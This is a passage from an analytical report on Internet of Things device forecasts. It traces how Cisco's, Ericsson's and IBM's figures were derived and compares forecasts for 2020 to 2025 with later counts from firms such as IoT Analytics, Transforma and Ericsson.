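From 2003 to 2010, the number of devices would have doubled 1.32 times, growing by a factor of 2.49 to 1.2 billion. By 2020 it would have doubled 3.2 times, growing by a factor of 9.2 to 4.6 billion. Evans published figures of 12.5 billion for 2010 and 50 billion for 2020, both about ten times the calculated numbers.

The growth rate does roughly connect the two printed figures. Doubling every 5.32 years multiplies 12.5 billion by 3.68 over ten years, which gives 46 billion, compared with the printed 50 billion.

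| Year | From 0.5 billion in 2003 (billions) | From 12.5 billion in 2010 (billions) | Printed by Cisco (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| 2010 | 1.2 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 2015 | 2.4 | 24 | 25 |
| 2020 | 4.6 | 46 | 50 |

The printed figures double exactly every five years from 2010, so Evans probably rounded the doubling time of 5.32 years down to 5. That accounts for the last 4 billion of the 50 billion. A larger problem is that the stated inputs cannot produce the figure of 12.5 billion for 2010.

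Evans attributed the count of 12.5 billion devices to the "explosive growth of smartphones and tablet PCs", but the paper does not break it down by type of device. The endnote for the count cites only Cisco's consulting group and the US Census Bureau, which supplied the population figure. In another endnote, Evans defends the calculation that leads to 1.2 billion. He concedes that nobody can know the exact number of devices, but argues that applying a constant doubling time to the 2003 count gives an estimate "appropriate for the purposes of this paper".

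Phones and tablets could not have accounted for Cisco's figure of 12.5 billion connected devices in 2010. Even if all of the world's roughly 5 billion mobile subscriptions had been internet devices, which was far from true, the total would have required another 7.5 billion devices. Tablets had barely begun to sell, and at the end of March that year Mehta still described Apple's iPad as forthcoming. Evans calculated that 12.5 billion devices came to 6.25 for each of the world's 2 billion internet users, but he took this as a reason to think his figure of 1.84 per person was low. IMS Research estimated the total at about 5 billion in August 2010.

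One possible explanation is that someone at Cisco used the wrong number from PhysOrg's *Internet Growth Follows Moore's Law Too* (2009). Evans took the doubling time of 5.32 years from that article, which opens with a different one, the 18 months of Moore's law, a rule of thumb about the number of transistors on a chip. Doubling the 2003 count of 500 million every 18 months gives 12.7 billion in 2010, close to the printed figure of 12.5 billion. The match could also be a coincidence, since a count of 12.5 billion from any other source would imply the same growth.

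Doubling every 18 months also reproduces the date in the paper's best-known historical claim. Evans defined the Internet of Things as the moment when connected objects outnumbered people, and claimed this happened between 2008 and 2009. Starting from the 2003 count, the number of connected objects would pass the world's population in the second half of 2008 if it doubled every 18 months, but not until about 2024 if it doubled every 5.32 years.

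Cisco's series therefore grows by 58% a year until 2010 and by 15% a year afterwards, and the paper does not explain the change. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 1.2 trillion devices in 2020. Evans could reasonably call the forecast cautious, because 15% a year was a modest growth rate and, as he pointed out, the forecast made no allowance for rapid advances in technology. But its 2010 base was very high, at about two and a half times IMS Research's figure of 5 billion. Applying Cisco's doubling time of 5.32 years to the IMS figure would have given 18 billion devices for 2020.

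Later counts did not support the base figure either. Brookings' *Sketching out the Internet of Things trendline* (2015) collected estimates from more than 30 sources, including 12.5 billion connected devices for 2010 but only 8.7 billion for 2012. The number of devices did not fall in those years, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or count something different. To get from 8.7 billion in 2012 to 50 billion in 2020, the number would have had to grow by 24% a year, well above the rate Cisco had assumed.

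### What the routing study measured

The doubling time of 5.32 years comes from *Evolution of the Internet and its cores* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2008), a study of how the internet's autonomous systems connect to one another. An autonomous system is a network, or group of networks, that one organisation, such as a university, internet provider or large company, runs under its own routing policy. The researchers represented each system as a point and drew a line between two points when the systems exchanged traffic directly.

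The growth rate came from routing data taken every six months from December 2001 to December 2006. The number of autonomous systems grew exponentially over those five years, with a doubling time of 5.32 years, so the network had not quite doubled by the end of the study. Cisco extended this rate to 2020, fourteen years after the data ended.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the centre of the internet develops in the same way as its edges, rather than to measure growth. They repeatedly removed the points with fewer than a given number of links until only a densely connected core remained. The most central part contained less than 0.3% of all the systems and hardly changed in size, while nearly all the growth took place at the edges. Engineers can use this result to test models of the internet's structure, but not to estimate the number of connected devices.

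An internet provider with ten million customers is one autonomous system. If each customer buys a tablet, the number of devices rises by ten million but the number of autonomous systems stays the same. The two would grow at the same rate only if the average number of devices per system stayed constant. Evans attributed the 12.5 billion to a boom in phones and tablets among people who were mostly online already, which implies that this average was rising quickly. If he was right about the boom, the routing study was the wrong source for the growth rate.

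Evans could have taken his growth rate from Forrester, the source of his base figure. Forrester's counts of devices for 2003 and 2005 implied growth of a little over 20% a year. This rate was based on only two rough counts, but it was more relevant than the one he used because it measured growth in devices.

### IBM's trillion

IBM forecast a trillion connected devices by 2015, which was twenty times Ericsson's figure and had an earlier target date. The trillion initially had no date. In November 2008 IBM launched a marketing campaign called Smarter Planet, and in a campaign text reposted by the blog digitalkidd (2008), it invited readers to "think of a trillion connected and intelligent things". The following May, Langer (2009), in *Uncover what is possible on a Smarter Planet*, told customers that the Internet of Things was "headed to 1 trillion". Langer's slide has a footnote citing a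 speech by IBM's chief executive, Sam Palmisano, for its numbers of internet users and mobile subscribers, but no footnote for the trillion.

The year 2015 seems to have been added to IBM's trillion-device forecast in 2010. Network Computing's *IBM's Smarter Planet Evolves From Vendor-Push To Market-Pull*, reporting from an IBM event, attributes to the company a forecast of a trillion connected devices by 2015 and 30 billion radio tags "this year". Langer had given 2010 as the year for the 30 billion tags, so the article dates from then. A slide shown to investors in IBM's *Smarter Planet* (2012) repeats the trillion-device forecast for 2015. This is presumably the 2012 forecast that IEEE Spectrum later cited as an example of how wild the numbers had become.

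None of these documents contains a calculation. The total was 5 billion devices in the summer of 2010 and would have had to nearly triple every year to reach a trillion by the end of 2015. Counting radio tags would not have closed much of the gap, because makers had sold only about 10 billion by the start of 2010.

In slides for a talk to an engineering society in January 2012, IBM (2012) considered whether a trillion connected objects was a reasonable figure. It divided a trillion by an eventual world population of 10 billion, which gives 100 objects per person, and by the world's 400 billion trees, which gives 2.5 sensors per tree. These calculations test whether the planet has room for a trillion connected objects, but not whether anyone would install them within three years. The time axis of the accompanying chart runs to 2100.

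IBM's figure of a trillion and Ericsson's figure of 50 billion both started as illustrations of a company's strategy. Ericsson's had a date from the beginning, while IBM's was used for more than a year before it had one. A date makes such a figure hard for readers to tell from a calculated forecast.

### How the number spread

Writers who repeated the figure of 50 billion often made it look newer than it was. RCR Wireless' *50B IoT devices connected by 2020* attributes it to Vestberg in 2011 and to Cisco in 2013, but Vestberg had first used it in 2009, and Evans had published Cisco's version in 2011. The list suggests that two companies reached the same conclusion two years apart, the second only seven years before 2020. Neither company had published a new calculation to support the later dates.

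Other estimates also relied on the 50 billion figure. TechRadar's *The Internet of Things will be a $3 trillion industry by 2020* cites "Cisco's research" for both the 50 billion things and the $19 trillion opportunity they would create for businesses. To check the $19 trillion, readers would have had to trace the 50 billion back to a count for 2010 that nobody had explained.

By 2015, people had begun to treat repetition of the 50 billion figure as evidence for it. Brookings noted that industry documents had "parroted" the number and that some researchers took this to mean nobody was verifying it. But the same article said the figure was credible enough for the industry to keep using it, and that numbers from chip designers and makers, a group in which it included Cisco, were probably among the most credible. Its table lists six forecasts of "connected devices" for 2020: two of 30 billion,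 two of 50 billion, one of 75 billion and one of 100 billion. The median is 50 billion. Using the median limits the effect of one extreme forecast, but it doesn't correct for forecasters copying one another or sharing the same optimism.

Ericsson kept using the figure while its own view of the market changed. In March 2015 its chief technology officer still presented a chart of 50 billion connected devices in 2020. The chart, in *ICT transformation & the networked society* (Ewaldsson and Pellbäck Scharp, 2015), shows these devices as a third wave, after 1 billion connected places and 5 billion connected people. The first wave took 100 years, the second 25 and the third 15. These three points were chosen to illustrate acceleration and do not provide a growth rate for connected devices.

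The consultant Nick Hunn wrote in *Ericsson slashes cellular IoT device forecast by 20 billion* that the original 50 billion had included about 20 billion IoT devices with their own cellular connections. Ericsson cut that part to just over 1 billion for 2020 but, by Hunn's account, kept the total at around 50 billion. It could do so by assuming that most devices would connect over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a cable to a gateway, such as a box in a house or a car. Hunn estimated that about 600 million gateways would then need to serve 30 to 50 sensors each, or 18 to 30 billion devices in total, roughly enough to replace the cellular connections Ericsson had removed from its forecast.

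Both companies soon dropped the figure of 50 billion. By 2016, Ericsson expected 28 billion devices by 2021, according to IEEE Spectrum. A later Ericsson forecast put the total at around 29 billion by 2022, including 18 billion IoT devices. Evans, who had left Cisco and co-founded the start-up Stringify, had lowered his forecast for 2020 to 30 billion. He was a little surprised that other people still cited 50 billion. He told the magazine that people "tend to latch onto numbers that seem really hard to fathom". He still thought there could eventually be trillions of connected things, but he did not give a year.

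## Device forecasts compared with later counts

About 21 billion devices were connected at the end of 2020, less than half the number that Ericsson and Cisco had forecast. The market research firm IoT Analytics put the total at 21.7 billion in its *State of the IoT 2020* (2020), made up of 11.7 billion IoT devices and 10 billion phones, laptops and other computers. Its *Connected IoT device market update* (2024) gives a revised IoT figure of 11.3 billion for 2020, which lowers the total to 21.3 billion. Forecasts that included phones and computers should be compared with 21.3 billion, and forecasts of the IoT alone with 11.3 billion.

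### How firms estimate the number in use

Most firms estimate the installed base from sales and update it each year:

installed base = last year's base − devices retired + (sales × share ever connected)

Firms have reasonably good data on device sales, but they have to guess many of the other figures in their counts. IHS Markit, for example, used round numbers for the share of devices that are connected, 90% for communications devices and 50% for devices in cars. If the true share for cars were 40% or 60%, the count of connected devices in cars would be a fifth lower or higher.

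The assumed lifespan matters even more. The analyst firm Transforma Insights estimated in *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026) that 5 billion IoT devices were sold in 2025 and that 21 billion were in use at the end of the year. If sales had grown 8% a year until then, the rate the firm expects for the next decade, these figures would imply that a device stays in use for about five years. With a lifespan of seven years, the same sales would put about 28 billion devices in use.

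Firms also have to decide what counts as one device. IoT Analytics leaves out phones, computers, consumer tablets and radio tags, and counts a device with two kinds of connection only once. Where sensors are wired to a gateway, it counts only the gateway. Its main count of 16.6 billion devices for 2023 therefore left out an estimated 23.4 billion wired sensors and similar devices, including factory instruments, smoke detectors and security cameras, but included wireless sensors that also depend on a gateway.

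Adding the wired devices would bring the IoT total for 2023 to 40 billion. With roughly 10 billion phones and computers, the world would then have had 50 billion connected devices, only three years later than Ericsson and Cisco forecast. This comparison favors the forecasts, because factories had wired up instruments long before 2010 and including them would also raise the starting count.

### Forecasts for 2020

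Forecasts for 2020 fell as the date approached. In August 2014, ABI Research's *The Internet of Things Will Drive Wireless Connected Devices to 40.9 Billion* still forecast that the number of wireless devices would rise from 16 billion to 40.9 billion by 2020. By 2015, Gartner had forecast 25 billion, according to Electronic Design's *How big is the IoT*, but it had cut this to 20.8 billion when IEEE Spectrum collected forecasts in 2016. IDC then expected 28.1 billion and IHS Markit 30.7 billion. That same year, Cisco's annual outlook for network traffic forecast 26.3 billion, about half the figure its futurist Dave Evans had published in 2011.

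The last column of the table compares only the IoT part of each forecast with the 11.3 billion IoT devices in use. For forecasts that included phones and computers, it subtracts the 10 billion in use in 2020. ABI's own split put phones, computers and other "hub" devices at 32% of its total. Gartner's earlier forecast is assumed to have left out phones and computers, as its 2016 forecast did.

| Forecaster and date | Years ahead | Phones and computers included | Forecast (billions) | Count for 2020 (billions) | Forecast ratio | Ratio for IoT part |
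|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson, April 2010 | 11 | yes | 50 | 21.3 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Cisco, April 2011 | 10 | yes | 50 | 21.3 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| ABI Research, August 2014 | 6 | yes | 40.9 | 21.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Gartner, by 2015 | 5–6 | no | 25 | 11.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| IDC, 2016 | 4 | no | 28.1 | 11.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Gartner, 2016 | 4 | no | 20.8 | 11.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| IHS Markit, 2016 | 4 | yes | 30.7 | 21.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
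| Cisco, 2016 | 4 | yes | 26.3 | 21.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| IoT Analytics, mid-2020 | 0.5 | no | 11.7 | 11.3 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

All of these forecasts were too high. The eight made between 2010 and 2016 had a median of about 2.1 times the later count. Forecasts that included phones and computers looked more accurate because nearly half the total was devices that were already common and easy to predict. The 2016 forecasts from IHS Markit and Gartner were almost equally wrong about IoT devices, although IHS Markit's looked much more accurate overall.

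For the IoT part, the error clearly shrank as the horizon got shorter. The ratio of forecast to later count fell from 3.5 at ten or eleven years to between 2.2 and 2.5 at about six years, and to between 1.4 and 2.5 at four. Most of this improvement came from the shorter horizons, because the later forecasters were not much better at judging growth. If each error is spread evenly over its horizon, six of the eight forecasts were too high by between 12% and 16% a year. Cisco's 2016 forecast was too high by about 9% a year, and IDC's by about 24%.

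In 2016, Gartner counted 6.4 billion IoT devices and forecast 20.8 billion for 2020, which required growth of 34% a year. From that count, actual growth to 2020 was about 15% a year. Gartner overestimated growth even though it had already lowered its own forecast and the forecast of 50 billion was clearly too high by 2016.

The pandemic explains little of the shortfall. Even if it eliminated a full year of 15% growth, adding that growth back would bring the 2020 count to only 13 billion IoT devices. The lowest forecast from 2016 included about 16 billion.

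The choice of 2020 count affects the ratios more, because other firms counted fewer devices. *The IoT Myth* (Webb and Hatton, 2020), a set of slides about why the forecasts failed, gives Transforma's estimate as 8.5 billion. ABI Research counted 6.6 billion. Using Transforma's figure raises the ratio from 1.8 to 2.4 for Gartner's 2016 forecast and from 2.5 to 3.3 for IDC's.

ABI's 2014 forecast cannot fairly be compared with its later count, because the firm probably narrowed its definition in between, perhaps by dropping the accessories it had included in 2014. The forecast implied about 28 billion devices other than hubs, more than four times the 6.6 billion that ABI later reported. But by ABI's 2014 figures, about 9 billion such devices were already in use that year, and their number is unlikely to have fallen by a quarter during a period of rapid growth.

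Definitions matter most for the forecasts of Juniper Research, which continued to predict about 50 billion devices after Ericsson and Cisco had dropped that number. In 2016 Juniper forecast more than 46 billion IoT devices, sensors and actuators by 2021, according to i-SCOOP. In 2018 it forecast more than 50 billion by 2022, according to TelecomLead's *Ericsson Mobility Report on 5G and IoT connections*. These forecasts were 3.8 and 3.5 times IoT Analytics' main counts of 12.2 billion for 2021 and 14.3 billion for 2022. Even with wired sensors included, the total had reached only 40 billion by 2023, so Juniper's forecasts were at least 15% too high for 2021 and 25% too high for 2022.

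Ericsson's later forecast was also more accurate than its first. By 2016 it expected 28 billion connected devices in 2021, including phones and computers. It later counted 14.6 billion IoT devices for 2021. Adding the 10.5 billion phones and computers it had counted in 2017 gives a total of about 25 billion, so the forecast was 1.1 times the count. Using IoT Analytics' lower counts, the forecast would be 1.3 times the count.

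In the same publication, Ericsson compared some of its old forecasts for phones and other subscriptions with what happened, but it left out connected devices. Its 2011 forecast of 2.6 billion smartphone subscriptions in 2016 was too low, as there were 3.7 billion. Its forecast of 550 million for laptops and tablets with mobile connections was three times the actual 180 million. Ericsson explained that people had connected these devices through their phones instead.

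### The "41 billion missing devices"

In early 2020 Eseye, a company that sells connections for IoT devices, announced that the number of connected devices was 41 billion short of the 50 billion forecast. It used a current estimate of about 9 billion, "with many of those being mobile phones". Security Buyer's *41 billion missing IoT devices* reported Eseye's suggestion that this might be the biggest missed prediction in the history of IT.

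Eseye's 9 billion cannot have included many phones. Ericsson counted 7.5 billion mobile phones and 1.6 billion computers and tablets in 2017, a total of 9.1 billion before adding any meters, cars or cameras. Eseye's figure is much closer to counts that leave out phones, such as Transforma's 8.5 billion. Eseye therefore seems to have compared a forecast that included phones and computers with a count that excluded them.

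When the forecast and the count cover the same types of device, the shortfall is about 29 billion (50 billion minus 21.3 billion). That is still a very large miss, but Eseye overstated it by about 12 billion devices. Its figures also imply that the forecast was more than five times the actual count, when it was 2.3 times the count. Webb and Hatton made a similar comparison when they wrote that Transforma's figure of 8.5 billion was less than 20% of the number predicted.

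Eseye could defend its calculation with one version of Ericsson's forecast, a 2011 slide that assigned all 50 billion connections to machines and listed another 6 billion for people. IoT Analytics' count falls 39 billion short of that version, which is close to Eseye's figure. But Cisco's forecast, which Eseye also cited, included smartphones and tablets in its starting count.

IoT M2M Council's *Why was the IoT vision so drastically wrong?* pointed out in response to Eseye that Vestberg had called the number a vision. Its writer had once made forecasts for an electronics magazine by phoning companies, asking what they expected in the next year and averaging the answers. The writer remembered the results as mostly right, which is plausible for one-year forecasts. The mid-2020 forecast in the table was also close.

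### How much of Cisco's error was in its starting count

Cisco's 2011 forecast was 2.35 times too high. Cisco started from 12.5 billion devices in 2010 and assumed the number would quadruple in ten years. A better count for 2010 is needed to tell how much of the error came from the starting number and how much from the growth rate, but the available counts come from different firms.

Cisco's starting count was 2.5 times IMS Research's estimate of about 5 billion devices. If IMS Research's estimate is right, the number of devices then grew by a factor of 4.3 by 2020, and the growth factor Cisco assumed was 0.94 times that. Cisco's high starting count would therefore account for its whole overestimate, and its low growth assumption would have reduced the error slightly.

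If the starting count was higher, growth accounts for more of Cisco's error. One estimate that Brookings collected was 8.7 billion devices for 2012. Applying the average growth rate from 2012 to 2020 to the two years before 2012 gives about 7 billion for 2010. Cisco's starting count was then off by a factor of 1.8 and its growth by a factor of 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, the starting count accounts for about 70% of the total error.

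Most, and perhaps all, of the error was already in Cisco's device count for the year before publication. Correcting that count would have improved the forecast more than better knowledge of the future. Evans took his growth rate from a study of internet routing that did not count devices, yet the rate was more accurate than his starting count.

In 2016, however, Cisco itself counted 16.3 billion devices for 2015. Evans had forecast 25 billion, 1.5 times as many. If Cisco's count and IMS Research's are both right, the number of devices grew by about 27% a year in the first half of the decade and by only 5 or 6% a year in the second. Phones could explain part of the slowdown, because most people who wanted a smartphone had one by the end of the decade. Cisco may also have counted more kinds of device than IoT Analytics did. For 2014 alone, ABI counted more than 16 billion devices and Strategy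 Analytics fewer than 12 billion.

### Why one firm counts 21 billion devices and another 4 billion

IoT Analytics put the number of IoT devices at 21.1 billion at the end of 2025, as reported in *Enterprise IoT hits USD $324bn as AI drives autonomy* (Salivio, 2026). Transforma's count was 21 billion, and Ericsson's *IoT connections outlook* gives 22.3 billion. Analysys Mason's worldwide total for the same year is far lower, at "more than 4 billion", according to *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue* (Saunders, 2026).

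Nearly all of the gap comes from differences in which connections are counted. Analysys Mason counts only cellular and low-power long-range connections, the only kinds listed in Saunders and Kasujee's *IoT forecast* (2026). It leaves out televisions on home Wi-Fi, Bluetooth watches and Zigbee light bulbs. Ericsson's table separates the two groups, with 17.5 billion devices on short-range connections and 4.9 billion on wide-area ones. The wide-area figure is not far from Analysys Mason's total.

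The three larger counts differ more in their breakdowns than in their totals. IoT Analytics puts cellular connections at 22% of the IoT, or about 4.6 billion, while Transforma puts them at 11%, or 2.4 billion, so Transforma must count about 2 billion more non-cellular devices to reach the same total. Most of the disagreement over cellular connections concerns China.

| Source | Cellular or wide-area IoT connections (billions) | Share in China | Connections elsewhere (billions) |
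|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson, 2025 | 4.5 | about 70% (North East Asia) | 1.4 |
| IoT Analytics, 2024 | 4.1 | 74% (three Chinese operators) | 1.1 |
| Analysys Mason, 2025 | more than 4 | about two thirds | about 1.4 |
| Transforma, 2025 | 2.4 | 54% | 1.1 |

The four estimates for the rest of the world fall between 1.1 and 1.4 billion, but those for China range from 1.3 billion to around 3 billion. Transforma builds its forecasts country by country from more than 250 separate uses. One possible explanation for the wide range for China is that Chinese operators report SIMs that cannot all be matched to a device in use, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this or rule it out.

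IoT Analytics expects 39 billion IoT devices in 2030 and more than 50 billion by 2035, according to IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025). If the number of phones and computers stays at about 10 billion, the total number of connected devices will reach 50 billion around the end of 2030, ten years later than Ericsson and Cisco forecast. Ericsson's current outlook gives almost the same date. Transforma expects growth of 9% a year instead of 13%, which would move the date to near the end of 2033. Webb and Hatton judged in 2020 that the original forecasts were plausible in size but "just misjudged in their timespan". They may be right, but being at least ten years off on a ten-year forecast is as large an error as being off by a factor of 2.3.

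### Forecasts for 2023 and 2025

Some later forecasters, who had seen earlier forecasts miss, did much better. In November 2017 Ericsson forecast 19.8 billion IoT devices for 2023. IoT Analytics counted 16.6 billion that year, so the forecast, made six years ahead, was 1.2 times the count. Ericsson's counts for 2021 and 2025 suggest about 18 billion for 2023, which would lower the ratio to 1.1.

In mid-2018, IoT Analytics forecast 21.5 billion IoT devices for 2025, only 2% more than it eventually counted. Its forecasts over the next four years were far less accurate. It raised the figure to 30.9 billion in November 2020, which was 46% too high, then cut it to 27.1 billion in September 2021 and 27 billion in May 2022, both 28% too high. Its September 2024 forecast, made little more than a year ahead, was about 300 million too high, only slightly closer than the 2018 forecast, which was off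 by about 400 million.

The much larger errors of 2020 to 2022 are unusual, because forecasts with shorter horizons usually have smaller errors. The 2018 forecast seems to have benefited from two surprises that cancelled out. The firm wrote in 2020 that the IoT had been booming in China "at levels that seemed unimaginable a few years ago", and that people had bought more wearables and smart speakers than it had assumed. It then assumed the boom would continue to 2025. But the pandemic and a chip shortage slowed growth, and the total ended close to the 2018 forecast.

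The firm cut its forecast in 2021 and 2022, but each new total required slightly faster annual growth than the last because fewer years remained to reach it. The 2020 forecast required growth of 21% a year, the 2021 forecast 22%, and the 2022 forecast 23%, counting from the firm's estimate for the end of that year. The firm acknowledged the shortages each time but expected growth to speed up once they ended. Actual growth from 2020 to 2025 averaged 13% a year. If growth continues at that rate, as the firm now expects, the number of devices will reach 30.9 billion around the end of 2028, three years late.

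IoT Analytics was too optimistic about low-power long-range networks, which it expected to carry 2.5 billion connections by 2025, up from 423 million in 2020. Ericsson's figures imply at most 2.3 billion, even if every remaining 2G and 3G connection is included. This shortfall can explain only part of the total overestimate of nearly 10 billion, so much of the rest was presumably in short-range devices.

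IoT Analytics has been far more accurate about the year in progress. Its forecasts for the end of each year from 2020 to 2024, made during that year, were too high by 4% in 2020 and by 1 or 2% in the other years. Errors of that size hardly matter to a reader, but all five were in the same direction, even though the firm already had some of each year's data.

### Cellular connections and China

Ericsson made one forecast that was clearly too low. In November 2017 it expected the number of cellular IoT connections to grow from 0.5 billion that year to 1.8 billion in 2023. IoT Analytics counted 4.1 billion in 2024 and estimated growth of 16% that year, which implies about 3.5 billion in 2023. Ericsson's own counts for 2021 and 2025 imply about 2.9 billion, if growth between them was steady. The ratio of forecast to actual connections is therefore between about 0.5 and 0.6.

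Ericsson corrected the forecast within seven months, raising the figure for 2023 to 3.5 billion in June 2018. Ericsson's *5G on a roll, cellular IoT deployments ramping up* (2018) attributed the increase to large-scale deployments in China. Chinese operators had chosen a low-power cellular technology called NB-IoT for nationwide use in utility meters, other city services and farming. Their share of the world's cellular IoT connections rose from 27% in 2015 to 75% in 2020, according to IoT Analytics.

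| Ericsson's forecast | Target year | Forecast (billions) | Later count (billions) | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 2023 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| June 2018 | 2023 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| November 2019 | 2025 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| June 2020 | 2025 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 1.2 |

Part of the error in Ericsson's 2017 forecast came from its count for that year, which it estimated at 0.5 billion connections and revised to 0.7 billion in June 2018. If the revised figure is correct, the original estimate was 0.71 times the actual count. Connections then grew by a factor of five rather than the forecast 3.6, so the forecast growth factor was 0.72 times the actual one. The two underestimates contributed about equally to the error.

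The regional figures support Ericsson's explanation that the surprise came from China. Its June 2018 forecast assigned 2.2 billion of the 3.5 billion connections in 2023 to North East Asia, which left 1.3 billion for the rest of the world. By Ericsson's latest count, the rest of the world had only about 1.4 billion at the end of 2025, so it reached 1.3 billion about two years later than forecast. Ericsson was therefore too optimistic about these devices outside North East Asia, although it had underestimated their total number in other forecasts. The 2018 forecast of the total was almost exactly right because faster growth in China made up for slower growth elsewhere.

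Ericsson nearly doubled the cellular part of its IoT forecast for 2023 without changing the total. In November 2017 it forecast 17.4 billion short-range devices and 2.4 billion wide-area ones. In June 2018 it forecast 15.7 billion and 4.1 billion, which also add up to 19.8 billion. Some years earlier, Ericsson had similarly kept its total of 50 billion while cutting the cellular part. It may have had separate reasons to expect fewer short-range devices in 2018, and the lower short-range forecast did prove more accurate. But deployments of cellular water meters in China were no reason to expect fewer short-range devices such as smart speakers, and the unchanged total suggests that Ericsson adjusted the parts to fit it.

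An older Ericsson forecast was probably too low as well. According to Hunn, Ericsson had cut the cellular IoT part of its forecast for 2020 from about 20 billion to just over 1 billion. It counted 1.3 billion such connections at the end of 2019 and 1.9 billion at the end of 2021, which suggests about 1.6 billion for 2020. The original forecast was more than twelve times that estimate, and the reduced one was about a third below it. But ABI Research counted only 840 million cellular connections in 2020, which would make even the reduced forecast slightly too high.

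After 2018, Ericsson's forecasts of cellular connections were again too high, though not by much. In November 2019 it forecast 5 billion for 2025, and the following year it raised this to 5.2 billion despite the pandemic (Blackman, 2020, *A 2019 surge, a 2020 wobble, a 2025 boom*). The later count was 4.5 billion. Transforma counted only 2.4 billion, less than half of either forecast, so how accurate the forecasts were also depends on how many connections there are in China.

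## Why devices were connected more slowly than expected, and what they earned

Forecasters in the 2010s could count the objects that might go online, but they knew much less about how many owners would pay to connect them and keep them connected. Getting an object online and keeping it there takes several steps, and an owner can give up at any of them.

### From an object to a connection in use

Webb and Hatton give the example of a public rubbish bin with a sensor under the lid. The sensor could report how full the bin is, so that crews would stop emptying bins that are half full. They call the concept sound. The city therefore has a reason to connect the bin, but many other objects offer no such reason.

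The city then has to buy a sensor with a radio module and pay for a network. The network service costs little. Hatton's *The Internet of Things Myth part 2* estimated that operators could expect revenue of perhaps $1 to $2 a year from a low-power connection. Choosing a network was harder, because several incompatible low-power systems competed during the 2010s while mobile operators switched off the 2G or 3G networks that older devices used. A module that worked on several networks was safer but cost more. Even a large operator could close its network. NTT DoCoMo had expected in 2001 to connect 40 million refrigerators, but around 2020 it announced that it would close its low-power NB-IoT network in Japan.

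Sensors are also hard to install. Chui, Collins and Patel (2021) found in *Catching up to an accelerating opportunity*, a market review for the consultancy McKinsey, that 80 to 90% of deployments were in existing sites, where installers have to adapt old equipment without stopping it for long. Almost every large deployment needed some custom work.

A city can use sensors to find out which bins are full, but it cannot send a lorry to each one, because its routes are fixed and it has a set number of lorries and crews under contract. The sensors save money only if the city reorganises collection around them. Hatton argues in *The Internet of Things Myth part 3* that companies find such changes harder than adopting the technology. When the pest-control company Anticimex began monitoring its traps remotely, it also had to change how it scheduled staff and dealt with customers.

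If the city gets this far, it still has to protect the sensors from attackers, update their software and change their batteries. On NB-IoT, batteries have often run down sooner than suppliers promised. When the sensors wear out, the city has to decide whether to replace them. In two surveys two years apart, the consultancy Bain found that business customers saw security, integration and uncertain returns as the biggest barriers. On average, they would have paid about 22% more for devices that addressed their security concerns.

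The losses at these steps compound. Suppose owners face seven steps (reason, cost, installation, integration, security, maintenance and replacement) and 90% get past each one. Only 48% of the objects would end up connected and in use, so a forecast that counted every object would be 2.1 times too high, even though no single step looked like a serious obstacle. If 80% got past each step, the forecast would be almost five times too high.

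How often people replace products also limits how fast a market can change. Hatton (2020), in *The Internet of Things Myth part 1*, points out that people replace mobile phones every two or three years but keep lighting and music systems far longer. If a product lasts 15 years and every new one is connected from today, a third of those in use will still be unconnected after ten years. If the product lasted only three years, all of those in use would be connected within three years.

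### The assumption that everything would be connected

*The Internet of Things Myth*, an April 2020 book by Matt Hatton, who founded the analyst firms Machina Research and Transforma Insights, and William Webb, a wireless engineer, argues that the industry went wrong mainly by assuming that everything would and should be connected. Hatton and Webb say that connecting most objects is worth little and adds cost, complexity and security risk. Their examples include connected dental floss, a Bluetooth iron costing over $1,000, and a kettle that can be switched on from another room, although its owner still has to stand beside it. In March 2019, Amazon discontinued a button that reordered a single household product. The button's likely buyers already had smartphones that could do the same job.

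Hatton and Webb also blame how suppliers sold the technology. Webb told Bicheno (2020), in *The IoT industry is broken, but can it be fixed?*, that perhaps the most important mistake was to expect connected devices to sell like mobile phones. Business customers usually want a complete service rather than just a device, and few companies can deliver one alone. An airport that wants to track all the equipment needed at an aircraft stand, for example, has to choose a network that will last ten years, build databases and software, and find a way to identify cargo that arrives from airports using other systems. Some makers of household products also behaved like app developers and disabled garage doors, lights and music systems that customers had expected to last for decades.

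Hatton had been more cautious than most at the start of the decade. By his account, Machina Research forecast in late 2011 that there would be 12 billion devices in 2020. If that figure excluded phones and computers, it was only 6% above IoT Analytics' later count and 1.4 times Transforma's. Hatton is more likely to remember this forecast than a less accurate one, but a much more accurate figure than Cisco's 50 billion was available in the year Cisco published it.

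The argument about pointless gadgets fits homes less well than expected. Chui and colleagues found that homes were the only one of nine settings where McKinsey's 2015 estimates of economic value had been too low for both 2020 and 2025. The share of households in developed countries using devices such as robot vacuum cleaners rose from 3% to 10%. Factories had a much clearer business case, yet McKinsey's 2015 estimates of their value in 2020 were 2.5 to 3 times its later ones. A robot vacuum cleaner works out of the box, whereas a factory sensor has to work with old machines, company software and the people who schedule repairs. The difficulty of fitting devices into existing operations therefore seems to explain more of the industrial shortfall than a lack of reasons to connect them. Hatton and Webb describe both problems but give the first more prominence.

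Defenders of the early forecasts say that the trend was right and only the date was wrong. Hatton and Webb partly agree, since they consider 50 billion devices plausible at a later date. In Cisco's *Why We're Still Just Getting Started on the IoT Journey*, an employee with more than twelve years' experience of connecting equipment admitted to being unhappy with progress but thought the industry was only beginning to gain momentum. The claim about the date can be tested only if its supporters give a new one, because otherwise no shortfall could count against it.

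Stephen Carson, Ericsson's strategic marketing manager, gave a different explanation to the IoT M2M Council in January 2020. He said the company had assumed almost everyone would have about ten connected devices, which had come true in many developed countries but not in Africa and other poorer regions. This explanation does not fit the forecast of 50 billion devices. At ten devices each, they would belong to 5 billion people, so the forecast already left out more than a third of the world's population, or about twice the population of Africa. Most of the shortfall must have been among people whom Ericsson expected to own ten devices.

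### What the surveys of failed projects measured

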